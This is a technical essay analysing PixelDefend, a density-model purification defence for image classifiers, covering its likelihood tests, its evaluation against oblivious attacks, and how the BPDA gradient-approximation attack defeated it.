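The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among flagged inputs. Operators can control it with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets the cut-off using all the p-values in a batch. Bates and colleagues prove that this works on average with held-out reference images, even though the p-values are dependent because they are all computed from the same images.

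That dependence does cause problems for some other methods. Fisher's test, for example, combines many p-values to judge whether a batch contains any outliers. Bates and colleagues show that when the batch is three times the size of a large calibration set, the test's nominal false-alarm rate of 5% becomes 20.5%. Anyone pooling PixelDefend's p-values to detect a wave of attacks would need to correct for this.

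The test also flags only images with low likelihood. An image more probable than every training image gets a p-value of 1, the least suspicious result possible. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a PixelCNN is "only sensitive in one direction", meaning that it readily detects changes that lower the likelihood but not those that raise it.

Unusually high likelihood can also be a warning sign. Nalisnick and colleagues give the example of a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions, centred on a plain grey image. The grey image is the most probable single point, but random draws almost never look like it, because each draw differs slightly from the centre in thousands of dimensions and these differences add up to a large distance.

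One remedy is to flag both ends of the ranking. Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, a paper that shares two authors with PixelDefend, describe a version that measures how far T is from the middle:

T_perm = | T − N/2 |

With a cut-off that allows 1% false alarms, this version flags roughly the 250 lowest and 250 highest ranks out of 50,000. The input with T = 499 would now pass because the test splits its false alarms between the two ends. The 2019 paper reports that even this version failed to detect unfamiliar images reliably, partly because density models can give some natural images from other datasets much the same likelihoods as images from their training dataset. It also reports that adversarial images could evade the test.

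### Testing one image or many

Before PixelDefend, *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) used a statistical test to show that adversarial examples differ from normal data. The test compares a batch of suspicious inputs with a batch of clean ones using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions. It needs no density model, but it does need enough suspicious inputs to show how they are distributed.

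On MNIST's handwritten digits, 50 FGSM images were enough for the test to succeed in all 200 trials. An attack that altered only a few pixels required 100, and the test missed an attack on decision trees even with 500. The method can detect that a system is under attack but not which inputs are adversarial.

PixelDefend's test needs only one suspicious input because the PixelCNN has already been trained on 50,000 clean images. Song and colleagues also tried it on a wider range of attacks, including DeepFool and CW. But the test reduces each image to a single number, its likelihood. Two image distributions can differ greatly and still produce the same distribution of likelihoods, and the test then has no power to tell them apart.

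Batch tests have also missed attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) found that the test used by Grosse and colleagues failed against CW images on CIFAR-10 even with 10,000 inputs. Zhou and colleagues found that a newer version, which compares a classifier's internal features, detected 91% of attacked batches of 100 images but only 59% of batches of 20. Their own method also measures how widely the features spread and how they respond to noise. It detected nearly all attacked batches of 10 images at a perturbation budget of about 1.6% of the colour range.

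### Random noise and a constructed classifier

Random noise gave images very low p-values but did not reduce the ResNet's accuracy much, which the covariate-shift hypothesis does not easily explain. Song and colleagues attribute this tolerance of noise to the inductive bias of neural networks, the assumptions built into their design and training. They argue that the training images do not require this tolerance, so another classifier could do equally well on clean images and still fail on noisy ones.

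To demonstrate this, they construct such a classifier. It first computes the input's bits per dimension. Below 4.5, it returns the ResNet's label, and at 4.5 or above, it returns a random label, which is right one time in ten. Of the 10,000 clean test images, 175 score above 4.5. After random noise with a budget of 8, 9,874 of them do. The ResNet's own accuracy is 92.0% on the clean images and 87.3% on the noisy ones, so the constructed classifier's accuracy is roughly:

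Clean images: 92% × 0.9825 + 10% × 0.0175 ≈ 90.6%

Noisy images: 87.3% × 0.0126 + 10% × 0.9874 ≈ 11.0%

These figures assume that the ResNet is equally accurate on both sides of the cut-off, but the conclusion doesn't depend on this. Whichever images the ResNet gets right, the constructed classifier's expected accuracy is at least 90.4% on clean images and at most 11.1% on noisy ones.

By the same counts, the cut-off detects 98.7% of noisy images and wrongly flags 1.75% of clean ones. This near-perfect separation is unsurprising because such noise takes many bits to encode.

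The construction proves that good accuracy on clean images does not guarantee good accuracy in low-probability regions. The training data barely constrain a classifier's behaviour there, so it depends on the classifier's design. This supports part of the covariate-shift argument.

The constructed classifier does not show that low probability makes ordinary networks fail. It fails on improbable images because Song and colleagues wrote that rule into it. The unmodified ResNet classified about 8,730 of the 10,000 noisy images correctly. At most 126 of those can have scored below 4.5, so it must have been right on at least 8,604 of the 9,874 improbable images, or 87%.

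Low probability alone was not enough to make this network misclassify an image. The direction of the change also mattered, since FGSM did far more harm than noise with the same budget. Low likelihood could still help detect an attack, but making an image more probable might not restore its correct label.

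## Tests with attacks that ignored the purifier

The likelihood measurements did not show whether making an attacked image more probable restores its correct label. Song and colleagues tested this by attacking images, purifying them and counting how many the classifier then got right. Their best result on CIFAR-10, at an attack budget of 8, was 70% accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks. But the attacks ignored the purifier, so this figure is limited evidence of security.

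### How the experiments worked

Song and colleagues ran random perturbation, FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and CW against the ResNet and the VGG, at several budgets on each dataset. The defence radius stayed at 16 for CIFAR-10 and 32 for Fashion MNIST.

According to the instructions for their code, Song and colleagues trained a classifier, attacked it and saved the adversarial images. They then ran PixelDefend over the saved images and gave the results to the classifier. The purifier played no part in the attack, so these were oblivious tests, although the paper calls the attacks "white-box". Uesato and colleagues describe this as a transfer attack, in which an attacker makes adversarial images for one system and submits them to another, here the same classifier with a purifier in front.

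The researchers compared PixelDefend with several other defences on the ResNet:

- **Adversarial training** used either FGSM or BIM examples. The budget varied at random during training so that the network would not specialise in one perturbation size.
- **Label smoothing** trains the network on softened labels. The correct class gets a target slightly below 1, and the other classes share the remainder. This makes the loss gradients very small.
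- **Feature squeezing** reduces the number of colours, to 32 on CIFAR-10 and 8 on Fashion MNIST, and then smooths the image with a 2 by 2 median filter. Like PixelDefend, it changes the image before classification.

The comparison with adversarial training was unequal because the attacks on PixelDefend targeted only the classifier behind the purifier. An adversarially trained network has its defence in its weights, so an attack on the network targets the whole defence.

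### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows accuracy on clean images and under the strongest attack at each budget, meaning the attack that left the lowest average accuracy.

| System | Clean | Budget 2 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, no defence | 92% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet trained on BIM examples | 87% | 74% | 32% | 6% |
| ResNet with PixelDefend | 85–88% | 71% | 46% | 24% |
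| VGG with PixelDefend | 82% | 80% | 61% | 48% |
| FGSM-trained ResNet with adaptive PixelDefend | 90% | 81% | 70% | 56% |

Oddly, the paper lists 85%, 85% and 88% for the purified ResNet on clean images at the three attack budgets, although clean images involve no attack and the radius was the same each time. Differences of two or three points elsewhere in the results may therefore mean little.

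PixelDefend clearly helped against these attacks, but the paper's statement that models with PixelDefend "consistently outperform other methods" against the strongest attack is not quite right. At a budget of 2, the ordinary ResNet with PixelDefend scored 71%, while the ResNet trained on BIM examples scored 74%.

The results for individual attacks at a budget of 8 show where the improvement came from. All of these are for the ResNet:

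| Defence | Random | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 15% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Label smoothing | 88% | 54% | 8% | 20% | 2% |
| Feature squeezing | 82% | 20% | 0% | 75% | 78% |
| FGSM training | 88% | 91% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| FGSM training and feature squeezing | 84% | 67% | 2% | 85% | 83% |
| BIM training | 87% | 52% | 32% | 48% | 42% |
| PixelDefend | 83% | 46% | 46% | 80% | 78% |

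Several defences did well against some attacks and failed almost completely against others. The FGSM-trained network classified 91% of FGSM images correctly, the same share as for clean images, but none of the CW images. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, warn that training on a single-step attack can distort the gradients near each image so that they no longer point towards an adversarial example. Testing with FGSM alone would then make the network look far more robust than it is.

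PixelDefend's high scores against DeepFool and CW are weak evidence for the density model, since feature squeezing did nearly as well with a simple filter. Images from these two attacks tend to lie just across the classifier's decision boundary, where slight smoothing can bring them back. A larger budget made little difference to these attacks, which reduced the undefended ResNet to 12% and 7% accuracy even with a budget of 2. PixelDefend's accuracy against them was the same at all three budgets. For a transfer attack, Carlini and colleagues recommend images that the original model misclassifies with high confidence, because these are more likely to fool the second system.

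The BIM results are better evidence that the PixelCNN contributes something simple smoothing does not. Accuracy was 46% with PixelDefend and 0% with feature squeezing. However, the researchers' code had an option to apply feature squeezing during the attack as well as during evaluation. If they used it, feature squeezing faced a harder test than PixelDefend did.

BIM was also no stronger than FGSM against the purified ResNet, although it had been much stronger against the bare one. Carlini and colleagues treat this pattern as a warning sign, because an attack that takes many steps should beat a single-step attack. The likely explanation is that BIM used its extra steps to exploit details of the bare classifier, and purification removed much of that advantage. BIM also took only 2, 10 and 20 steps at the three budgets. Carlini and colleagues write that attacks with this step size and a budget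 of 8 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps.

Random noise is a fairer test of purification because it isn't aimed at any particular system. With heavy noise (a budget of 16), PixelDefend raised the ResNet's accuracy from 76% to 84%. With light noise (a budget of 2), it lowered accuracy from 92% to 82%, a larger drop than the noise itself had caused.

### Where the 70% comes from

According to the abstract, PixelDefend increased accuracy on CIFAR-10 "from 32% to 70%" against the strongest attack. The 32% came from a ResNet trained on BIM examples, the best of the rival defences. The 70% came from a ResNet trained on FGSM examples and protected by adaptive PixelDefend, whose threshold the researchers had tuned with knowledge of the attacks. The ordinary ResNet with purification alone scored 46%.

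Most of the difference between 46% and 70% came from adversarial training. With ordinary PixelDefend, the FGSM-trained ResNet scored 68% under its most damaging attack. (The paper's summary column gives 69%, but the FGSM entry in the same row is 68%.) The adaptive threshold added one or two percentage points under attack.

Combining purification with FGSM training worked much better than using either alone. With FGSM training alone, the network scored 0% against the strongest attacks, DeepFool and CW. Song and colleagues suggest that purified images still contain some of the perturbation, and that an adversarially trained network tolerates what remains. Against FGSM itself, however, purification reduced the trained network's accuracy from 91% to 68%, because the network had learned to handle FGSM images and the purifier made them less familiar.

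The choice of classifier also mattered. VGG with PixelDefend scored 61% without adversarial training. Song and colleagues attribute VGG's greater robustness to its dropout layers. They did not report results for an adversarially trained VGG, so the 61% has no direct baseline.

The 32% baseline was low for adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues had reported 46% for their CIFAR-10 network at the same budget, and Athalye and colleagues later measured 47% for that approach. The comparison is rough because the networks and training procedures differed, but purification alone only matched adversarial training, even though the attacks ignored the purifier. The exact figure may also depend on the implementation, since Uesato and colleagues measured 75% for their gradient-based version of PixelDefend on transferred FGSM images.

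### Results on Fashion MNIST

The headline result on Fashion MNIST is an improvement from 63% to 84% at a budget of 25. Here too, the lower score is for a BIM-trained ResNet and the higher one is for FGSM training combined with adaptive PixelDefend. But on this dataset, purification did well even without adversarial training. PixelDefend alone scored 74% on the ResNet and 82% on VGG, compared with 0% and 8% for the undefended networks. At a budget of 8, the best score rose from 76% with BIM training to 85% with several versions of PixelDefend.

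The 84% for adaptive PixelDefend is hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. The same FGSM-trained ResNet scored only 76% with ordinary PixelDefend, where BIM was the most damaging attack. The adaptive version differs only in that it leaves some images unpurified. That could not have raised accuracy, because this network got 0% of the BIM images right without purification.

Something other than the threshold must therefore have differed between the two results. It could have been the network, because Song and colleagues used two different ranges of budgets for adversarial training on Fashion MNIST, or it could have been the defence radius. So the extra eight points are not good evidence for the adaptive threshold.

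### The lowest average and the worst attack on each image

The "strongest attack" column gives each system's lowest average accuracy under any single attack. This can overstate robustness even against the five attacks tested, because different attacks may succeed on different images, and an attacker can choose a different attack for each image.

Let c(x, a) be 1 if the system labels image x correctly after attack a, and 0 if it does not. The column reports

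min over attacks a of [ mean over images x of c(x, a) ]

The stricter measure, which Athalye and colleagues recommend, takes the worst attack on each image before averaging:

mean over images x of [ min over attacks a of c(x, a) ]

An example with four images and two attacks shows the difference:

| Image | After attack A | After attack B | After the worse attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | wrong |
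| 2 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | right | right | right |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Each attack leaves the system with 50% accuracy, so a "strongest attack" column would show 50%. But an attacker who uses A on image 1, B on image 3 and either on image 2 reduces accuracy to 25%.

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls the stricter approach attack bundling and shows that the gap can be almost as large as possible. Suppose there are 100 images and 100 attacks, and each attack fools the system on only one image, a different one for each attack. Each attack alone leaves accuracy at 99%, but together they reduce it to 0%.

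PixelDefend's published averages only loosely limit the stricter figure. At a budget of 8, FGSM and BIM each caused the purified ResNet to mislabel 54% of the images. Accuracy against both attacks could therefore be anywhere from 46%, if they succeeded on the same images, to 0%, if their successes overlapped as little as possible and at least one succeeded on every image.

The real figure was probably much closer to 46%. FGSM and BIM follow gradients of the same classifier, so they are likely to succeed on many of the same images. Carlini and colleagues also report that the result for the worst single attack is often very close to the per-image result. The choice of measure therefore probably doesn't explain most of the gap between PixelDefend's 46% here and the 9% that Athalye and colleagues later found with an adaptive attack.

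Not every attacker can choose the best attack for each image. Goodfellow gives the example of someone who sees the image just before having to respond. An attacker must also be able to check which version fools the defended system, by submitting images to it or running a private copy. The per-image measure therefore assumes a somewhat better-informed attacker than the one in the PixelDefend experiments.

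Even the stricter measure is an average over images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a robust accuracy of 90% gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack. Two systems could have the same score at a budget of 8 even if one of them fails on some images after far smaller changes.

### What an oblivious test can establish

These experiments show that PixelDefend gives some protection against adversarial images made for a system without it. This could help an operator whose attackers reuse old adversarial images or don't know about the purifier. Uesato and colleagues think progress against such attackers is real, although they consider much of the reported progress against fully informed attackers illusory.

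As with any attack, the results also set an upper limit on robust accuracy, which is 46% for the ResNet with PixelDefend at a budget of 8. An oblivious test can therefore show that a defence is weak. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to such attacks "necessary but not sufficient" and consider these tests of very limited use.

The purifier changes which images the system gets wrong, so a high score does not show that adversarial examples are rare. An image made for the bare classifier may stop working after purification, while another image within the same budget may become adversarial because of the purifier's changes. The attacks in the tables could not search for these new adversarial images. Uesato and colleagues explain that a defended system can appear robust in a transfer test simply because its weaknesses differ from those of the original classifier.

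Uesato and colleagues found an extreme case in another purifier, a neural network trained to remove adversarial perturbations. It had won a competition in which the attackers did not know what defence they faced. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it kept 75% accuracy against images made for the undefended classifier, at a perturbation budget of 2. Its accuracy fell to 0% when the attack instead used gradients computed through both the purifier and the classifier.

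PixelDefend's purifier is much harder to attack in this way. Song and colleagues ran BIM against the whole system, but the gradients vanished and the attack left the images unchanged.

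## Why the authors could not get gradients through the purifier

An adaptive attack on PixelDefend has to change the received image so that the classifier makes a mistake after purification. If g is the purifier and f is the classifier, the attacker looks for an image x′ within the budget that maximises the loss of the whole system:

L(f(g(x′)), y)

BIM needs the gradient of this loss with respect to x′, which requires differentiating the purifier as well as the classifier. Song and colleagues tried to do this by unrolling the purifier, which means writing out its loop as one long chain of operations so that software can compute gradients through it.

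Song and colleagues report that the unrolled network was too deep and the gradients vanished, so BIM produced "adversarial" images identical to the originals. The attack took about 10 hours for 100 images on one TITAN Xp graphics card, or six minutes per image. That is about 1,300 times as long as purifying an image, and at that rate the full CIFAR-10 test set would have taken about six weeks.

An attack that returns the original image only measures accuracy on clean images, which was about 85% for the ResNet with PixelDefend. FGSM images made for the ResNet alone reduced the defended system's accuracy to 46% at a budget of 8. Athalye and colleagues consider it a warning sign when an attack with less access to a system lowers its accuracy more than one with full access.

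The same figures show that adversarial examples for the whole system existed and that some were easy to find. Accuracy fell from 85% to 46%, so the system classified at least 39% of the test images correctly but misclassified their FGSM versions.

Algorithm 1 is not differentiable as written because it picks the most probable value in each window. Song and colleagues describe their unrolled version as differentiable but do not say how they replaced this step. The instructions for their code cover attacks on the classifiers alone and a separate purification script, but no attack through the purifier, so they don't show the replacement either.

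### The hard choice of a value

Each purified value depends on the received value at that position, which sets the window, and on the purified values before it, which set the probabilities. A gradient has to account for both.

The derivative of the output with respect to earlier values is zero almost everywhere. Suppose the PixelCNN gives 130 a probability of 0.20, 131 a probability of 0.15, and every other value in the window a lower probability. A slight change to an earlier value might shift the first two probabilities to 0.199 and 0.151, but the output stays at 130 until they cross, and then it jumps to 131. The derivative is zero on both sides of the jump and undefined at the jump, so it cannot be used to tell that a larger change would alter the output.

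The dependence on the received value is different. Song and colleagues do not give its derivative, but it can be derived from Algorithm 1 if the probabilities have a single peak. Let m be the position of the peak, xᵢ the received value and ε the defence radius. Holding the earlier purified values fixed, the output is the peak clipped to the window:

- If m < xᵢ − ε, the output is xᵢ − ε and the derivative is 1.
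- If m lies inside the window, the output is m and the derivative is 0.
- If m > xᵢ + ε, the output is xᵢ + ε and the derivative is 1.

This is why, in the earlier example with a radius of 16 and a clean value of 120, the attacker's change disappeared when the peak was at 130 and remained in full when the peak was at 180. The ends of the colour scale add no further cases, because the peak always lies between 0 and 255.

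The derivative is probably zero for most colour values in a photograph. Suppose the model's prediction is a bell curve. At an uncertainty of 3 bits, the average for CIFAR-10, its standard deviation is about 2, and the actual value is almost never more than 16 from the peak. At 5 bits the standard deviation is about 8, and the output is at the edge of the window about 4% of the time. At 6 bits this rises to about 30%. The useful derivatives are therefore mostly in the parts of an image that the PixelCNN predicts worst.

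If the distribution has more than one peak, the output can also jump when the received value changes. Suppose there is a small peak at 110 and a larger one at 180. A received value of 126 gives a window from 110 to 142, and the output may be 110. A received value of 127 moves the window to 111–143, and if 143 is now the most probable value in it, the output jumps by 33. An attacker could exploit this jump but could not find it from the derivative, which is zero before the jump.

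### Softening the choice

The usual way to make such a choice differentiable is to replace the most probable value with a weighted average of all the values in the window:

x*ᵢ = Σ z · w(z), where w(z) is proportional to p(z)^(1/τ)

The temperature τ controls how closely the average follows the original rule. As τ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the most probable value, and the formula gives the same result as the original rule.

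The trade-off shows up with just the values 130 and 131 from the example above, with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.15. At τ = 1 the output is 130.43, and a small change in the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities changes the output by about 0.24 times as much, which is a usable slope. At τ = 0.01 the output is 130 to twelve decimal places, but the slope drops to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

A high temperature therefore gives useful gradients, but for a function that differs from the real purifier. If two peaks at 110 and 140 are equally probable, the average is 125, which the real purifier would not choose and to which the PixelCNN may assign low probability. Every later prediction then depends on that value.

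An image that fools this softened system might not fool the real one. Athalye and colleagues had a similar problem with their own differentiable approximation of the purifier. Using it to compute both the outputs and the gradients was "completely ineffective" against PixelDefend, but their attack worked when they used the real purifier for the outputs and the approximation only for the gradients.

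### A chain of up to 3,072 steps

Softening doesn't remove the second obstacle, which is the length of the calculation. Each step of the purifier takes the partly purified image and changes one colour value. By the chain rule, the derivative of the whole procedure is the product of the derivatives of its steps:

J = J₃₀₇₂ · J₃₀₇₁ · … · J₂ · J₁

Each factor is a Jacobian, a table showing how every output of a step responds to every input. To see how a change spreads, it helps to separate the two kinds of dependence. Let D contain the derivative of each purified value with respect to the received value at the same position, and let C contain its derivatives with respect to earlier purified values. The product then equals

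J = (I + C + C² + … + C³⁰⁷¹) · D

where I stands for the direct effect alone. The term C covers changes that pass from one purified value to a later one, C² those that pass through two such links, and so on. The longest path visits every colour value in the image.

If each link multiplies a change by 0.9, 100 links reduce it to about 0.00003 of its original size, and 3,071 links reduce it to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴¹. The 32-bit numbers commonly used in neural networks cannot represent positive values smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so a change on this path would become zero after roughly 1,000 links.

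If each link multiplied the change by 1.1 instead, the factor would grow to about 10¹²⁷, which is too large for the same format. Many paths also connect the same two values, and their effects can add up or cancel. The gradient may therefore explode or be dominated by a few paths. Athalye and colleagues group vanishing and exploding gradients together because a defence that feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next becomes an extremely deep network when unrolled.

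Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call gradients that a defence makes unusable "obfuscated", and they list PixelDefend under vanishing and exploding gradients. By their definitions it also belongs under "shattered" gradients, which are missing or incorrect because some operation is not differentiable. Replacing the hard choice of each pixel's value with a soft one addresses the shattering, but the gradients can still vanish or explode because they must pass through a long chain of pixel updates.

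### Why the images did not change at all

Depth explains why gradients become small, but small gradients should not have stopped BIM, because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient. A value with a gradient of 10⁻⁴⁰ moves as far as one with a gradient of 10. In Song and colleagues' experiments, each step moved a colour value by one unit. If they used the same version of BIM here, and "identical" is literally true, every gradient must have been exactly zero.

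Over a long chain, rounding can reduce a gradient to exactly zero, but only for values near the start of the image. The bottom row of a CIFAR-10 image has 96 colour values, so a change there can pass through at most 95 links. If each link kept 0.9 of the change, about 0.00004 of it would remain, and BIM could still use it. The last value in the image affects no later predictions, so its gradient does not depend on the length of the chain.

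A missing derivative with respect to the received values would explain the result better. In Algorithm 1, the received image affects the output only by setting the windows, because the PixelCNN's masks hide every value that the algorithm has not yet purified. A program that softens the choice within each window but treats the window's limits as constants has D = 0. The formula above then gives J = 0 for the entire image, however short the chain is.

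This is only a possible explanation, since the program's details are unknown. But the mistake is easy to make, because ordinary gradient software returns zero for a test such as "is this value inside the window?", so the window needs its own smooth replacement. If this happened, the experiment did not measure the effect of depth, and a shallower purifier would have produced the same unchanged images.

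### What the failed attack implies

Song and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples against the combined system are "hard to find in general". They give three reasons: the attack failed, the PixelCNN's likelihood is difficult to optimise, and the PixelCNN and the classifier are trained separately.

The failed attack shows only that one way of computing gradients did not work. Uesato and colleagues offer a useful way to think about such results. They define a system's obscurity to an attack as the gap between its loss on the worst images within the budget and its loss on the images that the attack finds:

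obscurity = worst-case loss − loss under the attack

If an attack returns every image unchanged, the measured loss is just the ordinary loss on clean images, whether the system has no adversarial examples or one next to every photograph. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking in advance whether an evaluation would detect adversarial inputs if they existed, and this evaluation could not have detected them.

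Testing the attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation, as Athalye and colleagues recommend, would have revealed this. An attacker who can set every colour value anywhere from 0 to 255 can turn an image of a ship into one of a frog, so a working attack should succeed on every image. With a gradient of zero, BIM would have returned the ship image unchanged.

The 10 hours of computing are also weak evidence of security, because that is how long one unsuccessful method took, and an attacker might find a faster one. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence does not become more robust because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Long computing times can still discourage some attackers in practice, but they don't make adversarial examples rarer.

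Researchers later had similar trouble with purifiers based on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) attributes the apparent robustness of these purifiers to "critical flaws" in how earlier attacks computed gradients through them. Such errors are easy to make when the purification loop is long, and the failed attack can look like a successful defence.

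#### The rugged likelihood surface

The second reason rests on the L-BFGS-B experiment, in which gradient search usually failed to make attacked images more probable. Song and colleagues infer that gradient attacks on PixelDefend would be especially difficult too. However, the experiment searched for the most probable image near the input, while an attacker needs any image within the budget that gets the wrong label after purification, even if that image is not particularly probable.

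The two problems overlap because an attack that differentiates through the purifier has to use the PixelCNN's derivatives. If those derivatives are misleading, the attack will work poorly, but this limitation of the attack doesn't show how many adversarial examples exist.

A rugged surface could even help an attacker who doesn't rely on gradients. In the example with two peaks, changing one received value by 1 changed the purified value by 33, about four times the attack budget of 8. The purifier might then enlarge a small perturbation instead of removing it. To exploit such a jump, an attacker would only need a way to compare the outputs on either side of it.

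#### Separately trained models

Of the three arguments, only the one about separate training might bear on whether adversarial examples are scarce. Song and colleagues reason that the PixelCNN and the classifier have independent parameters, so the direction that makes an image more probable is less correlated with the direction that makes the classifier fail. An image that fools both models should therefore be harder to find.

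They describe this as empirical evidence but report no measurement of the correlation. And low correlation would not by itself prevent an attack. Let u be the direction that increases the classifier's loss fastest and v the direction that increases the image's log-probability fastest, both of length 1. If c is the cosine of the angle between them, a small step of length 1 in the direction halfway between them makes this much progress towards each goal, relative to a step devoted to that goal alone:

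√((1 + c) / 2)

When the two directions are uncorrelated (c = 0), the attacker keeps about 71% of the progress on both goals. At c = −0.9 the attacker still keeps 22%, and the share falls to zero only when the directions are exactly opposed. The defence would therefore need the two models' directions to be strongly opposed, not just unrelated.

This calculation covers only small steps, and larger ones behave differently. All the attacks Song and colleagues tested lowered the likelihood, but random noise lowered it too. The drop may therefore come mostly from disturbed local texture rather than from conflict between the two directions. An attacker could try a perturbation that disturbs the texture less.

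Training classifiers separately has given limited protection, since some adversarial images fool several classifiers, even ones trained on different images. A PixelCNN is not a classifier, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that models with separate parameters can share weaknesses. In PixelDefend, the PixelCNN and the classifier also learned from the same training images.

Song and colleagues did not claim to have proved that the system was secure. They promised to release their code and wrote that they looked forward to "any possible attack from the community". Athalye and colleagues published a successful attack in February 2018. They thank Yang Song, PixelDefend's first author, for discussion in their acknowledgements, and Carlini (2018) states in conference slides that the team had shown its results to the defences' authors. The May 2018 revision of the PixelDefend paper nevertheless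 kept all three arguments and did not cite the attack.

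## The attack that approximated the backward pass

Song and colleagues' attack on the whole system failed because it needed the derivative of the purifier. Athalye and colleagues avoided needing it by running the real purifier on every image but computing gradients as if the purifier had left the image unchanged. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9%.

The technique is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the system on an input, and a backward pass, which works back from the loss to the input, multiplying by the derivative of each operation. BPDA changes only the backward pass.

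### From threshold neurons to purifiers

The idea comes from training networks that contain hard thresholds. A neuron that outputs 1 when its input is positive and 0 otherwise has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary training cannot adjust the weights that feed it. In *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) discuss a fix that they call the straight-through estimator and credit to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. On the backward pass, the program treats the threshold as the identity function, whose output equals its input and whose derivative is 1.

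The resulting gradient is biased, meaning it is wrong on average. For a single layer of neurons it still has the right sign, but not necessarily when it passes through several layers. In a small experiment on MNIST digits, Bengio and colleagues got a test error of 1.39% with straight-through units and 1.60% with the next best of the seven versions they compared.

BPDA uses the same idea to attack a network instead of training it, and it allows other stand-ins besides the identity. The attacker finds a differentiable function that roughly matches the troublesome operation, runs the real operation on the forward pass, and uses the stand-in's derivative on the backward pass. For example, a defence called thermometer encoding turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros that record which thresholds the value exceeds. Athalye and colleagues replaced each hard threshold with a sloping ramp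 on the backward pass. At a budget of 8, this reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, compared with 50% under an attack from the paper that proposed the defence.

A purifier g is meant to return nearly the same image, so g(x) ≈ x and the identity is the obvious stand-in. By the chain rule, the true gradient of the defended system's loss is

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) = Jᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y), evaluated at z = g(x)

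where J is the purifier's Jacobian, the product of up to 3,072 factors that caused the trouble in the unrolled attack. BPDA replaces J with the identity matrix:

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y), evaluated at z = g(x)

The attacker now needs only the classifier's gradient at the purified image, so the gradient no longer risks vanishing in the purifier's long chain of computations. In the final version of their paper, Athalye and colleagues say only that they used BPDA to attack PixelDefend, but in the February 2018 preprint they specify that the identity function stood in for purification on the backward pass.

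### The attack loop

The attack starts from the original image and repeats four operations:

1. Purify the current image xₜ to get zₜ = g(xₜ).
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss at zₜ.
3. Move each value of xₜ, the unpurified image, by a small step α in the direction given by the gradient's sign.
4. Clip each value to within ε_attack of the original and to the range from 0 to 255.

In one line:

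xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇_z L(f(z), y) at z = g(xₜ)) )

This attack is BIM, except that the attacker computes the gradient at the purified image. The attacker still applies each step to the unpurified image, because that is the one they will submit. The purified image may lie well outside the attack budget, and the system would purify it again anyway.

Each BPDA step requires one run of the purifier and one gradient of the classifier. At the 3.6 images per second that Song and colleagues reported, purification for 100 steps takes about 28 seconds per image, or about three days for the 10,000 test images on one graphics card. The unrolled attack took six minutes per image. If it used BIM's usual 10 steps for this perturbation budget, each of its steps took more than 100 times as long as a BPDA step.

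BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients, because each step is slightly inaccurate. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps for the defences they studied.

### Two steps on two pixels

Suppose an image of a ship has just two pixels, a = 100 and b = 140. The purifier has a radius of 16, so it can change each pixel by at most 16. Its density model gives 100 the highest probability for both pixels, and the probability falls steadily on either side. Purification therefore leaves a at 100 and lowers b to 124, the closest it can get to 100.

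A linear classifier computes a score for each label from the pixel values, and the highest score wins:

- ship: 0
- frog: a − b + 19
- truck: a + b − 245

The attacker's loss is the highest wrong-class score minus the ship score. The budget is 8, and the step size is 4 to keep the example short.

| | Submitted image (a, b) | Purified image | Frog | Truck | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (100, 140) | (100, 124) | −5 | −21 | ship |
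| After step 1 | (104, 136) | (100, 120) | −1 | −25 | ship |
| After step 2 | (108, 132) | (100, 116) | 3 | −29 | frog |

For the first purified image, "frog" is the closest rival. Its score rises when a goes up and b goes down, so the attack adds 4 to a and subtracts 4 from b in the submitted image. The purifier undoes the change to a but leaves the full change to b in place. "Frog" is still the closest rival after this step, so the second step moves a and b in the same directions and changes the label.

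An oblivious attack on the same image moves in a different direction. At the unpurified image (100, 140), "frog" scores −21 and "truck" scores −5, so the attack targets "truck" and raises both pixels. After two steps, the image is (108, 148), which the bare classifier labels "truck" with a score of 11. But the purifier turns this image into (100, 132), where both wrong labels score −13, and the defended system correctly labels it "ship".

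The BPDA image, by contrast, is adversarial only for the defended system. The bare classifier gives both wrong labels −5 at (108, 132) and labels the image correctly, so nothing guides an attack toward this image unless it runs the purifier.

### Why the identity is a reasonable stand-in

PixelDefend limits how much each colour value can change so that the image keeps its label. This limit also keeps the purified image close to the received one, which makes the identity a plausible approximation of purification. A defender could make the approximation worse by allowing larger changes, but that would also do more damage to clean images.

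However, closeness alone does not make the derivatives similar. With a radius of 16, raising a received value by 8 could in principle change the purified value by anything from −24 to 40 without breaking the limit. The limit therefore allows a step to have no effect on the purified value, or even to move it in the wrong direction.

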